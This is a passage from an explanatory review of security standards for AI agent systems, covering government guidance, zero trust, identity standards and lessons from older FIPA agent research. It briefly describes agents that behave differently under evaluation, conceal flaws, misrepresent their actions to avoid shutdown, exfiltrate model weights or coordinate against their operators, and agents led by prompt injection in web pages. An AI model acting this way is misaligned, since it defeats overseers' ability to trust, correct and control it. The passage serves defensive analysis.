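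Honest majorities offer the least protection. Byzantine agreement works whatever the members' motives, but only if a limited number of them misbehave. If all the members of a team run on the same model, they may all consider the conversion service a sensible choice and vote unanimously to approve the upload. Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams with no attacker and found that peer review wasn't a reliable safeguard there either. Using different models should help, though models trained on similar data may share some habits. A fixed rule about the customer folder doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

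Some uninstructed behaviour does resemble an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may act differently when they recognise an evaluation, conceal flaws they have found, or misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. Security researchers are used to assuming an opponent who knows the defence and tries to evade it. That assumption works well for testing such an agent, even if no person is directing it. The best remedy for the coder, though, may be a tool that produces the right file format, which would not deter an attacker.

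### New standards or better use of old ones

Officials and commentators disagree about whether all this calls for new standards. Those who favour existing standards point out that an agent is software that runs on ordinary machines and networks and faces many ordinary threats. The six agencies therefore want organisations to handle agents within their established security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) similarly argues that security staff need to reframe what they already know and give agents their own identities, controls and accountability. TechInformed points out that the agencies' controls follow zero trust, an established approach in which a system checks every request, regardless of where it came from.

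Existing standards can also do more than many companies use them for. Booth and colleagues list two that apply to the earlier examples. SCIM, a standard for managing identities, lets an organisation create, change or revoke an identity across many systems, so the company could remove a compromised coder from all of them at once. NGAC, a standard for access control, can change permissions in response to events. The company could use it to cut off the coder's access to customer data as soon as the coder reads an untrusted web page.

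The October practices seem to support this side as well. NIST, NSA and CISA list ten technical measures under their first practice. Eight refer to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many organisations already use, and a ninth refers to NIST's guide to incident response. Only the advice to give agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task has no such reference.

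The references weaken the point. One entry, on protecting networks from unauthorised access, is the reference for three of the eight measures: limiting communication between agents, closing off channels through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, and restricting network access. A company could follow that entry without considering whether two of its own programs might coordinate against it. The three agencies also write that control incidents raise considerations beyond established practice, because agents act autonomously and don't always behave the same way.

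The May guidance recommends existing frameworks, but it also calls the relevant standards immature and warns that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up and keeps relying on that initial decision. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use the agent to reach account functions that should require a new check each time. A defender of existing standards could reply that zero trust already requires those checks and the company in the scenario failed to apply it.

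That reply is convincing for much of what happens inside one organisation, which controls its own keys, network and logs. It is weaker where agents cross between organisations or where nobody has agreed on a measurement. No existing standard covers how to withdraw authority from every agent in an A2A chain. Agencies have not yet agreed on a severity scale for control incidents, and buyers lack a common test for comparing detectors. New standards could concentrate on these gaps. A separate AI security standard that also rewrote the rules on passwords and access would leave auditors with two sets of requirements, which might conflict.

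### Is the field repeating earlier work?

A similar argument divides researchers. Botti thinks that developers of language-model agents are overlooking decades of relevant results. In the late 2000s, a European programme on "agreement technologies" studied agents that negotiate on people's behalf and may choose whether to keep their agreements. Measures of trust and reputation helped each agent decide whom to deal with and on what terms. He argues that by 2010 researchers had partly solved the problems of coordinating many agents. He considers language-model agents promising and wants their developers to build on this work.

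Current methods partly support his view. DynaTrust updates its trust scores with a formula from 2002, and A2A's registries raise again the question of who vouches for a listing, which FIPA left open. Some old mistakes have also returned. FIPA's later standards did not require agents to authenticate themselves, and MCP still makes authorisation optional.

Petrova and colleagues see more learning from the past, arguing that MCP and A2A are simple because earlier standards were too complex and their formal vocabularies too brittle. They also describe a shift in how agent systems determine meaning. In FIPA's time, the platform's rules fixed what a message meant. The Semantic Web, a 2000s project to make web pages machine-readable, relied on labels attached to the data. Today the model infers the meaning.

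This shift limits how much of the old security work developers can reuse. The agent languages of the 1990s drew on speech-act theory, which treats utterances as actions, and each message declared whether its sender was informing the receiver or requesting something. If the researcher had passed on a web page as information, nothing would have caused the coder's program to carry out an order in its text. A language model may obey that order, so prompt injection has no close counterpart in the FIPA literature. Some newer defenses, such as the fixed fields in Maris, restore part of the old separation between information and requests.

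The field's growth may partly explain why earlier work has been forgotten. Petrova and colleagues counted how many computer-science publications used terms typical of each period. Terms for FIPA's agent languages peaked at 43.6 per 100,000 publications in 2003, while "agentic AI" reached 806.6 in the first five months of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because "agentic AI" is a much broader term than the name of a message format. Even so, many of today's authors have probably never used a FIPA platform.

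Petrova and colleagues also identify seven challenges that have persisted through all three periods, regardless of protocol. They expect further progress to depend less on protocol design than on the institutions that standards bodies, regulators and payment networks are now building. Botti's view is close to theirs on this point, since the FIPA experience he wants developers to study includes a security specification that no reported system used.
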